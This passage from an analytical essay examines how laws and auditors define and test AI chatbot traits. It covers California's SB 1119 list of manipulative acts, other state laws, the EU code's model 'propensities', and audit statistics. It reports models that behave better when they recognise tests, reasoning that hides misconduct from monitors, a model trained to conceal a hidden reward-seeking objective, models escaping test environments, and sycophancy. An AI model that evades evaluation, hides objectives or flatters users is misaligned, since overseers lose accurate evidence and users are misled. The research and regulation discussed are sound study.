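- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship
- encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support
- using "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context"
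- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return often
- discouraging the child from taking health or safety concerns to a suitable adult

The manipulative reply matches at least one item and probably two, because the chatbot claims to understand the girl in a way no one else does and invites her to rely on it. An investigator can establish this from the transcript, without engagement data or a theory of autonomy. The operator might still have a defense if its preventive measures were reasonable. The kind reply matches nothing on the list, although adding "I'm always here when you feel low" might change that.

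Now suppose the chatbot answers only, "You're right to drop her. You've clearly thought about this." The reply claims no special bond and its praise is mild, so none of the 14 items clearly covers it. California's law restricts flattery and emotional attachment but mostly doesn't restrict agreement, even though telling people they are right is the central case of sycophancy.

Some vagueness also remains, because an official has to decide when praise becomes "excessive" or "disproportionate". A seven-year-old's first poem, for example, may deserve more enthusiasm than a critic would give it. But to apply these words, the official looks at the praise and what prompted it, both of which appear in the transcript.

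The August 17 version included an even broader requirement, that operators ensure their chatbots did not pose an unreasonable risk of certain harms to minors. The Assembly removed that duty on August 28, along with a ban on expressing emotional attachment to a child.

A weaker version remains in the rules on risk assessment. Before releasing a new chatbot, the operator must assess the risk of harms that include severe and foreseeable psychological harm to "a reasonable child", and reasonably reduce the risks it identifies. If tests showed that constant agreement was causing such harm, the operator would have to act, even though agreement is not on the list. But the operator chooses the tests. The California Chamber of Commerce also doubts that anyone can say how a reasonable child would react, since the law covers everyone under 18 and children vary widely in resilience.

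Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A negligent violation that reached 10,000 children could cost $50 million. Families can sue over actual harm, but emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress.

### Time limits, notices and crisis referrals

Alongside the ban on flattery, SB 1119 has rules that need much less interpretation. By default, a child may use a companion chatbot for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day. The operator must turn off push notifications and, in most cases, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. The chatbot must refer a child at risk of suicide to a crisis service. The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human, conscious, sentient or capable of emotion.

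An inspector can use the operator's logs to check compliance with the time limit and search transcripts for claims by the chatbot to be human. A crisis referral is also easy to see, though someone has to decide whether the child's words called for one.

California's legislature replaced a vague word with a list of acts, but it also made the rule on AI notices less precise. The state's 2025 chatbot law, SB 243, required operators to remind known minors at least every three hours that they were talking to a machine. SB 1119 repeals that provision and requires a notice repeated "periodically during extended interactions". The California Chamber of Commerce complained in April that the bill did not define "periodically", and the final version doesn't either.

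The precise rules regulate things only loosely related to manipulation. A chatbot can, in the first minute of a one-hour session, tell a child that nobody else understands her. A 17-year-old who has used up the two hours on chemistry homework has to stop, unless a parent has changed the setting. TechNet, a technology trade group, raised this objection because the law covers general assistants as well as products sold as companions. Still, a time limit reduces a child's exposure to manipulation even when the operator's tests have missed it.

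### How other laws address manipulation

*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that 12 states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026. All 12 require providers to tell users they are talking to AI and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Ten also give minors extra protection, but the protections vary.

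Washington's law, which takes effect in 2027, has a list similar to California's. It requires reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" aimed at minors, such as acting hurt when the user wants to leave. Purpose matters again in its item on praise, which covers only excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use. California's item depends only on whether the praise suits the occasion. Washington also requires providers to prevent chatbots from expressly claiming to be human, whether the user is a minor or an adult.

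New York's current law imposes no special duties toward minors. But two child advocacy groups urged California to borrow from a newer New York bill, S. 9051, and the Assembly committee's staff thought that doing so would help prohibit simulated intimacy, affection or friendship. With a ban on such features, officials don't have to decide whether a particular expression of affection was manipulative, but harmless expressions are prohibited too.

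Connecticut takes a much stricter approach. Tobey and colleagues explain that a company may not offer a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Suppose one of these interactions is urging a child to avoid other people, and a chatbot does this in one of every 100,000 conversations. With 2 million conversations a month, it would happen about 20 times a month. The company would know that its chatbot was capable of this, so on a literal reading it could not offer the chatbot to minors, however rare the behavior was.

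A test of capability is simple to apply because one well-documented example may be enough. But almost any language model can produce almost any sentence if a user pushes hard enough. Newsom vetoed a California bill with similar wording in 2025, warning that it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. Courts might avoid that result by interpreting "reasonably foreseeable" to exclude very rare events, which would bring the capability test closer to a test of tendency.

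Colorado's law requires "reasonable measures" against responses that simulate emotional dependence or isolation from real-world support. In August 2026, its attorney general proposed rules that would clarify what counts as reasonable. The factors include what safeguards were available, how well they worked, and whether the company tested and monitored its product, corrected problems and kept records. For the chatbot that fails 20 times a month, an official would ask whether the company had looked for the failures and what it did after finding them. The company's duty is to try to prevent these responses, so one with good compliance records might satisfy it even if some children were harmed. Public comments on the rules closed on October 26.

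China's measures on human-like interactive AI services took effect in July 2026. A draft published by the Cyberspace Administration of China in December 2025 would have barred providers from adopting design goals such as replacing users' social contact, controlling their psychology or making them dependent. A regulator could look for such goals in planning documents and performance targets. But a ban on goals would not cover a model that became flattering because users clicked on flattering answers. The draft also contained behavior rules, such as requiring a reminder after two hours of continuous use and requiring a human to take over when a user expressed an intention to commit suicide.

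The 42 attorneys general proposed another method in their letter. They asked companies to separate decisions about model safety from revenue optimization. This would remove a temptation, as fiduciary law's ban on conflicts of interest does. It would not prevent accidental sycophancy, so they also called for pre-release safety tests and independent audits.

### Whether anyone can measure it

California's legislators had evidence that sycophancy is measurable. The committee's analysis relies on *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study published in *Science*. The researchers gave 11 models requests for advice, posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and descriptions of harmful or illegal acts. They measured how often each model endorsed the user's actions and compared the results with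 human responses.

On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. If people endorsed 40 of every 100 actions, the models would endorse about 60. This average includes ordinary conduct, although the committee's analysis describes it as a figure for deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior. For the Reddit posts, the researchers chose cases where the forum's consensus was that the writer was in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of them.

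The researchers also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. Some participants read replies to an invented dispute, and others discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. The researchers varied whether the replies were sycophantic. After a single interaction, people who received sycophantic replies were more convinced that they were right and less willing to take responsibility or repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

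These results are relevant to both parts of the deleted definition. People's willingness to return is evidence of an effect on engagement. The comparison between groups provides the baseline that the autonomy clause lacked, because it shows what people would have thought after a less flattering reply. However, a reply can change someone's mind without impairing their autonomy, as good advice does. The experiments also measured attitudes shortly after the conversation, so they do not show that anyone lost a friend.

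*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), which the committee also cites, explains how agreement can mislead even a careful reasoner. Suppose you think it equally likely that a colleague dislikes you or is merely busy. A colleague who dislikes you would be cold in 60 percent of encounters, and a busy one in 30 percent. You describe the past month to a chatbot, and it picks out four cold encounters. If those four were a fair sample, the chance that your colleague dislikes you would be:

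0.6⁴ / (0.6⁴ + 0.3⁴) ≈ 94%

But a chatbot looking to support your suspicion could have found four cold encounters in either case. Its selection is therefore almost no evidence, and the correct answer is still about 50 percent. Every encounter it mentioned was real, so a test of factual accuracy would not detect the problem.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people trying to discover a hidden rule behind sequences of numbers. An ordinary chatbot made people less likely to discover the rule and inflated their confidence about as much as one told to be sycophantic. People given random examples that fit the true rule discovered it five times as often.

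If every case in such a test involves a user who is in the wrong, a model can get a perfect score by blaming everyone, so a regulator would have to guard against this. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does so by presenting moral conflicts from both sides, as in the example of the two girls. The models told both parties that they were not in the wrong in 48 percent of cases. This is better evidence of a trait than the rate of agreement alone, because honest advice cannot favor both sides of the same dispute.

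Developers can reduce sycophancy. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies less than 6 percent of the time on prompts designed to provoke them, compared with 14.5 percent for its predecessor. Companies have since replaced the models in all these studies, so the figures are a poor guide to the chatbots that children use now. The studies' test methods still work on new models, and an operator could include them in the risk assessment that SB 1119 requires.

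### The case for leaving chatbots a personality

Some supporters of SB 1119 wanted it to go further. A California teachers' union asked for a ban on programming companion chatbots to simulate emotional intimacy, affection or friendship. The Center for AI and Digital Policy wanted to prohibit design features that simulate intimacy, authority or emotional need with children.

One objection to such bans is that a chatbot's persona may be part of what makes it safe. A chatbot with a caring character might notice, without a rule for the situation, that a child's question about medicine doses is really about self-harm. Anthropic warns that training a model on narrow rules can affect its behavior more broadly, so a model trained never to express concern may become indifferent to the child as well as cold in its wording.

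Children could also lose something they value. The committee's analysis quotes research by Fraser and colleagues that found users appreciate companion chatbots for comfort, constant availability and freedom from judgment. A lonely teenager who writes at midnight may be worse off if the chatbot's replies are formal and impersonal.

Warmth does not reliably make a model safer for users. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, trained five models to sound warmer. The models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points on tasks involving medical advice, facts and conspiracy theories. The warmer models were also more likely to confirm users' false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad. Other warm personas may not have the same effect, since a developer could train for honesty at the same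 time.

The better reply is that a law can prohibit manipulative conduct without prohibiting a persona. A good teacher can be warm toward a pupil without claiming to be the only person who understands them. SB 1119 as enacted still allows a chatbot to be patient, funny and kind, and to give a child information about abuse, neglect or bullying. The objection is much stronger against a complete ban on simulated friendship, which would cover much of the ordinary tone of supportive conversation.

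SB 1119's ban on encouraging reliance for emotional support comes closest to causing the problem. A cautious operator might train its chatbot to change the subject whenever a child mentions feelings, which would be overcautious in the same way as the example in Greenwood's loyalty test. The text does not require this, because comforting a child once is different from encouraging the child to depend on the chatbot. But the law penalizes encouraging reliance and, outside a crisis, has no comparable penalty for giving too little help.

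Companies might also defend their chatbots' personas as protected speech. The committee's staff think the First Amendment offers little protection to an AI system operating on its own, but they quote legal scholars who argue that a model whose speech people "meticulously craft" may be conveying those people's ideas. A company's constitutional argument would therefore be strongest if it had written the persona line by line. But if the persona told children that nobody else understood them, proof that the company had written those lines could also help a prosecutor show an intentional violation, which carries a maximum penalty three times as high.

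## The EU code's model propensities and how auditors test for them

California's legislators replaced a trait with a list of acts, but the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, keeps the traits and asks companies to measure them. The traits appear in its Safety and Security chapter, which covers only the most advanced models, those the EU's AI Act treats as posing "systemic risk". The code calls them "propensities" to distinguish them from capabilities. For example, nearly every current model can write a threatening letter, but few are inclined to.

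### The ten propensities

The chapter treats propensities as possible sources of systemic risk, alongside capabilities and circumstances such as the number of users. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text, they include:

1. misalignment with human intent
2. misalignment with human values, such as disregard for fundamental rights
3. a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, for example to manipulate or deceive
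4. a tendency to "hallucinate", produce misinformation or hide where information came from
5. discriminatory bias
6. unreliable performance
7. lawlessness
8. harmful resistance to having its goals changed, or "power-seeking"
9. "colluding" with other AI systems
10. failing to coordinate with other AI systems, or coming into conflict with them

The propensities the code lists differ in kind. Unreliable performance is more a defect than a disposition, and an auditor who tests one model alone will learn little about whether it colludes with other models.

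The definitions of lawlessness and deception do not depend on a model's motive. A model is lawless if it fails to show reasonable regard for the duties that the law would place on "similarly situated persons", or for other people's legally protected interests. O'Keefe calls this comparison with humans the fictive approach, and it means nobody has to decide whether software can owe a duty. Deception means behavior that "systematically" produces false beliefs in others, so an auditor can look for a pattern of misled users without a theory of what the model intended.

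### What a signatory must do

A company that signs the code does not promise a model free of these propensities. It promises to find out whether they create a systemic risk and to keep that risk acceptable. For each of the ten, the company has to:

- consider whether the propensity could be a source of systemic risk in its model
- if so, analyze the risk, including by testing the model, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be
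- decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin, and hold back or fix the model if it isn't
- describe the model's propensities in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
- monitor the model after release and update the report if its propensities change materially

The company writes the criteria for an acceptable risk itself, though it must justify them.

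Every signatory of the code must examine four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The description of loss of control includes misalignment, deception, resistance to goal changes and power-seeking, so a company cannot ignore those propensities. Lawlessness and discriminatory bias appear under none of the four risks. A company must still consider them when listing possible risks, but it may conclude that they pose no systemic risk in its model.

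The code also lets companies rely heavily on capabilities. A signatory must define its risk levels in terms of what a model can do, and may add propensities. Its evaluations must cover "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", and the "and/or" arguably allows a company to test only whether its model can cause a particular harm. If the model can't, its propensities hardly matter. That argument gets weaker as models improve, and a company whose model could do great damage has to show that the model won't do it.

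### Who may check, and what the AI Office can enforce

The company's own staff can do much of the testing. The code also requires independent outside evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one the company has already assessed, or the company has searched and found nobody qualified. Evaluators should have at least 20 business days for most tests, a version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, access to its internal activity. After release, the company must give independent evaluators free access for further tests, and it may not retaliate against those who publish their findings in line with its disclosure rules.

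The company's report to the AI Office must include at least five randomly chosen examples from each relevant evaluation, and the office can ask for more. Five examples show how a test works but are too few to confirm a failure rate.

AI providers can choose whether to sign the code, but they must meet the AI Act obligations behind it. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta has not signed, so it must show that it complies with the Act in another way. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2, 2025, into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

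The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can demand information from a company and, under the European Commission's *Article 92*, evaluate a model if that information is insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how much access the Commission may demand, which can include everything the company's employees can access and the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. The Commission can also make the company switch off its logging, which keeps the company from learning the evaluators' questions.

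The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* shows that a company can be fined only if it acted intentionally or negligently. A lawless model is therefore not an offense in itself. The Commission would have to prove, for example, that the company negligently failed to assess or reduce the risk, so the law comes closer to requiring an effort to prevent lawlessness than to requiring a model without it. The Commission could also restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases, according to a spokesperson quoted in September in Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

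The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. OpenAI and Anthropic then received questions about summer incidents in which their models escaped test environments and broke into outside organizations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. The Commission said it was still assessing the companies' replies.

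Both incidents happened during testing, and the Act exempts research, so legal experts question whether it covers them. If it doesn't, the AI Office may have little power over a dangerous propensity that appears before a model goes on sale.

Staffing is another constraint. Soares reports that the office's AI safety team had 38 people in July 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk (2026) describes an open letter warning that the most demanding obligations depend on companies' own declarations and urging the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

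### Choosing a yardstick

Verification starts with a standard for what counts as a failure. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model is lawless when it manages rental property. The standard could be housing law, such as the rule in the earlier example that a landlord must restore a tenant's heating within three days. The law is public, applies to every developer's model, and no developer can rewrite it. But it covers only part of what people want from a model, since a model can be tactless, evasive and fawning without breaking it.

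An auditor can instead test a model against the developer's own account of the character it intends, such as Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec. The EU code requires every signatory to give the AI Office a similar account in its report, specifying the principles the model should follow, how it should prioritize them and which topics it should refuse, along with the system prompt. The auditor can write test cases for each commitment in this document. A company can hardly complain that a standard it wrote is unreasonable, but it could write an undemanding one, so a good score shows only that the model has the character its developer described.

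These documents also leave many cases open. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) compared how twelve leading models answered more than 300,000 generated requests that forced a choice between two values, such as a business's profits and fairness to its customers. The models disagreed significantly in more than 70,000 cases. Three AI judges then assessed whether OpenAI's models had followed OpenAI's specification, but the judges agreed with one another only moderately. If competent readers disagree about what a document requires, an auditor can report that the document is unclear but cannot fairly record a failure.

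### From scenarios to a score

The auditor then writes scenarios about housing law. In one, a tenant's boiler breaks in January, a replacement costs $4,000, and the landlord has told the agent to keep spending down. The auditor varies the fine, the chance of an inspection, the tenant's tone and the language of the messages. Some scenarios should involve repairs that the law doesn't require, such as repainting a hallway, because otherwise an agent that approved every expense would get a perfect score for respecting the law.

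The auditor then runs the model in a simulation with the tools it would have in real use, such as email, a budget and a way to book plumbers. The EU code requires the tools to match those in real use, and requires evaluators to minimize the risk that a model hides what it can or would do. The auditor needs to run each scenario several times because a model's answers vary, and should keep the scenarios secret so that the developer cannot train on them.

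A simple program can score whether the agent booked a plumber within three days, but it cannot judge a message that warns the landlord about the deadline and asks for permission to spend the money. Auditors usually give such cases to a second AI model with written instructions and have people check a sample of its decisions.

Finally, auditors calculate the share of runs that failed, overall and for each condition. An overall rate of 2 percent could come from a model that occasionally loses track of the date, or from one that leaves the heating broken whenever an inspection is impossible, if that is the case in 2 percent of the scenarios. The second model is the "henchman" that worries O'Keefe and colleagues, and the overall rate alone would not distinguish it from the first.

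### What a clean result allows

A test with no failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If p is the true rate and n the number of independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

| Trials without a failure | Highest compatible rate | Failures per million conversations |
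|---|---|---|
| 300 | about 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | about 0.001% | 10 |

The same arithmetic gave the 30 million crash-free miles required of a self-driving fleet. A chatbot may have millions of conversations a day, so even after 3,000 trials without a failure, it could still fail thousands of times daily.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, but they often aren't. Suppose the 3,000 trials consist of 100 scenarios run 30 times each, and the model nearly always does the same thing when a scenario is repeated. The auditor then has little more than 100 independent trials, and the true rate could be as high as 3 percent. Adding scenarios would help much more than adding repetitions.

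Scoring errors also affect the results. If the AI judge misses one failure in five, 3,000 trials with no reported failures are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 0.125 percent, instead of 0.1 percent. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of good answers, it will report about 30 failures in the same number of trials for a model that never failed, so a person has to read every flagged case.

The rate also applies only to situations like those in the test. If the model fails in 2 percent of the heating scenarios, but only one real conversation in 10,000 involves a similar temptation, it would fail about twice per million conversations. The company's usage records are the best evidence of how common such situations are, so an auditor has reason to ask for them.

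Statistical methods can help estimate risks too rare to appear in a small test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each of many prompts was to produce a bad answer, even if the model had not yet given one. The highest of these probabilities rose regularly enough as they added prompts that they could forecast the risk for up to a thousand times as many. The forecast depends on real users asking the same sorts of things as the testers.

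### Whether a model has a stable character

An auditor who generalizes from tests assumes the model has a tendency stable enough to show up elsewhere. Psychologists have argued about the same assumption for people for nearly a century. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal. A child who cheated in one setting was only slightly more likely to cheat in another, and the average correlation between settings was about 0.23. In a 1973 experiment by John Darley and Daniel Batson, trainee priests and ministers passed a man slumped in a doorway. Sixty-three percent of those with time to spare offered help, compared with 10 percent of those in a hurry. The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris used such findings to argue that people lack the broad, stable traits that others attribute to them.

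Defenders of traits replied that a single act is a poor measure of anyone. Seymour Epstein showed in 1979 that people's behavior becomes much more predictable when researchers average it over many occasions. A standard formula shows why. If behavior in any two situations correlates at r, the correlation between the averages of two sets of k situations is:

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

When behavior in one situation correlates at 0.2 with behavior in another, it predicts that behavior poorly, but average behavior over 25 situations correlates at 0.86 with the average over 25 others. Both sides were therefore partly right, since honesty scores can predict how often someone will lie over a year and still be nearly useless for predicting whether they will lie this afternoon.

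The evidence on language models is similarly mixed. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato and colleagues (2025) gave personality questionnaires to more than 25 models. Changing the order of the questions shifted some scores by up to 20 percent, and large models were unstable too. In the experiments on sponsored recommendations, about twenty extra words from the user removed the bias toward the sponsor. But the 2026 research on fine-tuning found that a change in a model's answers about medicine predicted a change in its answers about home repairs, which would be surprising if models had no general tendencies.

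An auditor should therefore average over many wordings and settings, and report how much the results varied. An average is enough for a regulator who wants to know how many tenants will be left without heating, but if one failure could be catastrophic, the regulator also needs to know the worst case.

Auditors can put a model through the same situation a thousand times, which psychologists cannot do with a person. But a model's character can change much faster than a person's usually does, because a developer can replace it with one update. The EU code requires a new report when further training materially changes a model's propensities. If the company made the change deliberately, the report is due before release.

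### Asking the model about itself

Asking a model whether it respects the law would be much easier than testing its behavior, but its answer may not show how it will behave. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to personality questionnaires with their behavior in tasks that measured traits such as risk-taking and sycophancy. The answers did not reliably predict the behavior. When the researchers instructed a model to adopt a personality, its answers changed as expected, but its behavior often did not.

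Self-descriptions can still contain information. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, trained models to choose risky gambles. The models then described themselves as bold and risk-seeking, although the training examples never described them that way or used words such as "risk". Auditors can use such answers as leads, but the answers are weak proof because developers also train models on how to talk about themselves, and a model may have learned the description without the behavior.

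### Models that recognize a test

Models may behave better when they know they are being tested, as people do when they know an inspector is watching. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 transcripts from tests and real use and asked models to tell the two apart. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick out the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human comparison group.

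Models sometimes behave differently when they recognize a test. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly against its users or developers. The rate of covert acts in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the model also often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert behavior. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from the model suspecting that it was being tested.

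Anthropic checked for the same problem in its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model by suppressing internal features linked to recognizing tests. Misbehavior became somewhat more common, so the ordinary tests had made the model look better than it was. In early 2026, the evaluation company Apollo Research found no egregious misbehavior in preliminary tests of Claude Opus 4.6. But the model's outputs so often referred to being tested that Apollo thought it could conclude little about the model's alignment without many more experiments. Developers have since released more capable models, and there is little reason to expect them to be worse at recognizing tests.

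Test recognition can greatly weaken the statistical evidence. Suppose a model passes 3,000 trials but recognized 90 percent of them as tests and would have behaved well in those however it usually behaves. Only the other 300 trials show how it acts when it thinks the situation is real, so the highest failure rate in real use consistent with the results rises from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. If the model recognized every trial, the test sets no upper limit on that rate.

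One remedy is to make tests more realistic, for example by building them from real conversations. An auditor can also run each scenario in two versions, only one of which has an obvious sign that it is a test. If the model breaks the law more often in the version without the sign, its conduct depends on whether it thinks someone is checking. If the rates are equal, the auditor can be somewhat more confident in the results, though the model may have recognized both versions as tests. The EU code counts it as deception when a model detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms. It also requires companies to show that test results are a fair guide to behavior outside the test, and companies can compare the two by monitoring the model after release.

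### Reading the reasoning and looking inside

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which can help an auditor distinguish between agents that behave identically. Suppose two agents leave a tenant's heating broken. The first misread the deadline and wrote that it was next Thursday. The second wrote that the landlord should wait because the expected fine was only $200. Only the second has shown disregard for the law. Baker and colleagues (2025) found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* that a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught far more cheating on programming tasks than one that saw only its actions.

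Models sometimes leave things that influenced a decision out of their written reasoning, and training that penalizes reasoning about misconduct can teach a model to stop writing it down while continuing the misconduct. Incriminating reasoning is therefore stronger evidence than innocent-looking reasoning. The problem may be growing. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

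Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, looked for patterns linked to traits such as sycophancy. They instructed a model to be sycophantic, then to avoid sycophancy, and subtracted the average activity in one condition from the average in the other:

trait direction = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

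The result is a direction in the model's internal space. When the researchers pushed the model's activity along this direction, the model became more sycophantic, which is better evidence than a correlation. Measuring activity along it also helped predict how strongly the trait would show in an answer and which training data would strengthen the trait.

Such a measurement could show an auditor, before any test scenario catches a failure, that an update has moved a model toward a trait. It could also provide evidence that doesn't depend on the model's written output. But the researchers studied two fairly small models, and a direction that captures flattering language may miss a model that agrees with users in a dry tone. So a low reading might mean that the trait is absent or that the auditor measured the wrong thing. Internal evidence is most useful for deciding where to test next and for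 checking whether behavior in the tests has an innocent explanation.

### A blind search for a hidden objective

Auditors rarely learn whether their methods work, because nobody knows a model's true traits. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues addressed this problem by giving a model a secret trait and asking other researchers to find it.

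Developers often train models with a reward model, a program that scores answers. The researchers, mainly at Anthropic, invented 52 flaws that such a program might have, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained a model on fictional documents describing the flaws, and then trained it to exploit most of them. The model also exploited flaws that had appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had acquired a general objective of getting high scores from the reward model rather than just a set of odd habits. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this objective when asked.

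Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model, without knowing the objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three identified the objective. They searched the training data, questioned the model in unusual ways, and used a tool that separates the model's internal activity into recognizable features. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not identify the objective.

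The experiment shows that auditors can discover a trait that a model conceals, at least under favorable conditions. The teams knew there was something to find, and the experiment didn't include a normal model to check for false alarms. The teams could also trace the trait to the fictional documents in the training data, whereas a trait that arises by accident might not have such a clear source. With only four teams, the difference in access may not fully explain the difference in results.

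Access is still the most likely explanation, which matters for deciding who should conduct audits. Under its July 2026 regulation, the Commission can now demand the same access a company's employees have. That could include training data as well as weights, which is roughly what the three successful teams had. An outside researcher using a chatbot through its public website has access similar to the fourth team's.

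## How a court could establish an AI system's trait

An auditor tests a model to predict how it will behave, whereas a court usually starts with a past injury and a record of one user's conversations. The court then has to decide whether the system's general tendencies explain what went wrong. Judges have long experience with this kind of reasoning about people, but US law mostly forbids using a person's general tendencies to explain what they did on a particular occasion.

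### How law proves character in people and companies

Under Rule 404 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a lawyer can't use someone's character to show that they acted in keeping with it on a particular occasion. If a driver denies running a red light, the injured cyclist can't call the driver's neighbors to testify that he is reckless. General traits predict single acts poorly, as Hartshorne and May found with schoolchildren, and jurors might hold the driver liable just because they dislike him.

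The rule has many exceptions. A lawyer may use someone's other acts to prove something narrower, such as knowledge or intent. A lawyer may also use evidence of habit, such as testimony that the driver rolls through the same stop sign every morning. And a lawyer may prove character when it is part of the claim. Someone who sues a company for hiring a violent guard, for example, has to show that the guard was violent. Critics complain that the exceptions let lawyers show juries character evidence by calling it something else.

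Licensing bodies judge character directly. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority approves people for senior jobs in finance only if they are "fit and proper", which covers honesty, competence and financial soundness. US states require new lawyers to have "good moral character". Applicants must prove their fitness, and both tests rely on records such as convictions, disciplinary findings, debts and references, and on whether the applicant was candid about them. In 1957 the US Supreme Court called good moral character "unusually ambiguous" and warned that any definition would reflect the prejudices of whoever wrote it. The law professor Deborah Rhode later argued that such reviews were inconsistent and poor at predicting misconduct.

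Companies can have a character in law too. Section 12.3 of Australia's Criminal Code lets prosecutors attribute intention, knowledge or recklessness to a company by proving that its "corporate culture" directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to the offense, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. The Code defines culture as an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice, so a prosecutor could use bonus schemes or evidence that staff reasonably expected a senior manager to approve the offense. The provision can therefore apply even when a company's written rules forbid the conduct, if its managers reward it. But the definition is broad, a large company may have several cultures, and prosecutors have rarely used the provision.

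### What a court could examine

Rule 404 restricts evidence of "a person's character", so its wording does not cover a chatbot. US courts also let injured people present evidence of other accidents involving the same product if the circumstances were similar enough. A plaintiff can therefore argue that a chatbot flattered a particular user because it flatters everyone, although the rule would normally exclude the same argument about a person.

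Jacob Irwin's lawsuit against OpenAI illustrates what evidence a court might use. Irwin came to believe in a theory that would let people travel faster than light, and spent 63 days in psychiatric facilities. In an *Amended Complaint* (2025), he alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic". Logs of other conversations could show whether ChatGPT also praised other people's doubtful theories. Courts can order companies to produce such logs, and in a copyright case a federal court has ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymized conversations. Training records could show whether the company rewarded agreement, and internal messages could show what its staff knew about the result.

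An expert could also run the same model again, which nobody can do with a person. The expert would restore the conversation up to the disputed reply, generate the reply a thousand times and count how often the model praised the theory. To separate flattery from ignorance, the expert would then change one fact, attributing the theory to a rival whom the user wants to refute. A model that knows too little physics would still praise the theory, while a sycophantic one would now call it flawed.

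Reruns can help with causation as well. Suppose the original model gives dangerous encouragement in 24 percent of reruns, and a less flattering version does so in 4 percent. On the simplest reading, the chance that the less flattering version would have avoided a given dangerous reply is:

(0.24 − 0.04) / 0.24 ≈ 83%

This figure easily meets the civil standard of proof, unlike the 2.6 percent that the same calculation gave for the self-driving fleet. But it applies to a reply, so the plaintiff would still have to connect that reply to the injury.

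### Why reruns may fail

Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so rerunning the same prompt many times produces a range of replies. If the disputed reply appears once in 10,000 runs, the log is still genuine, but the reply looks more like a rare slip than a tendency.

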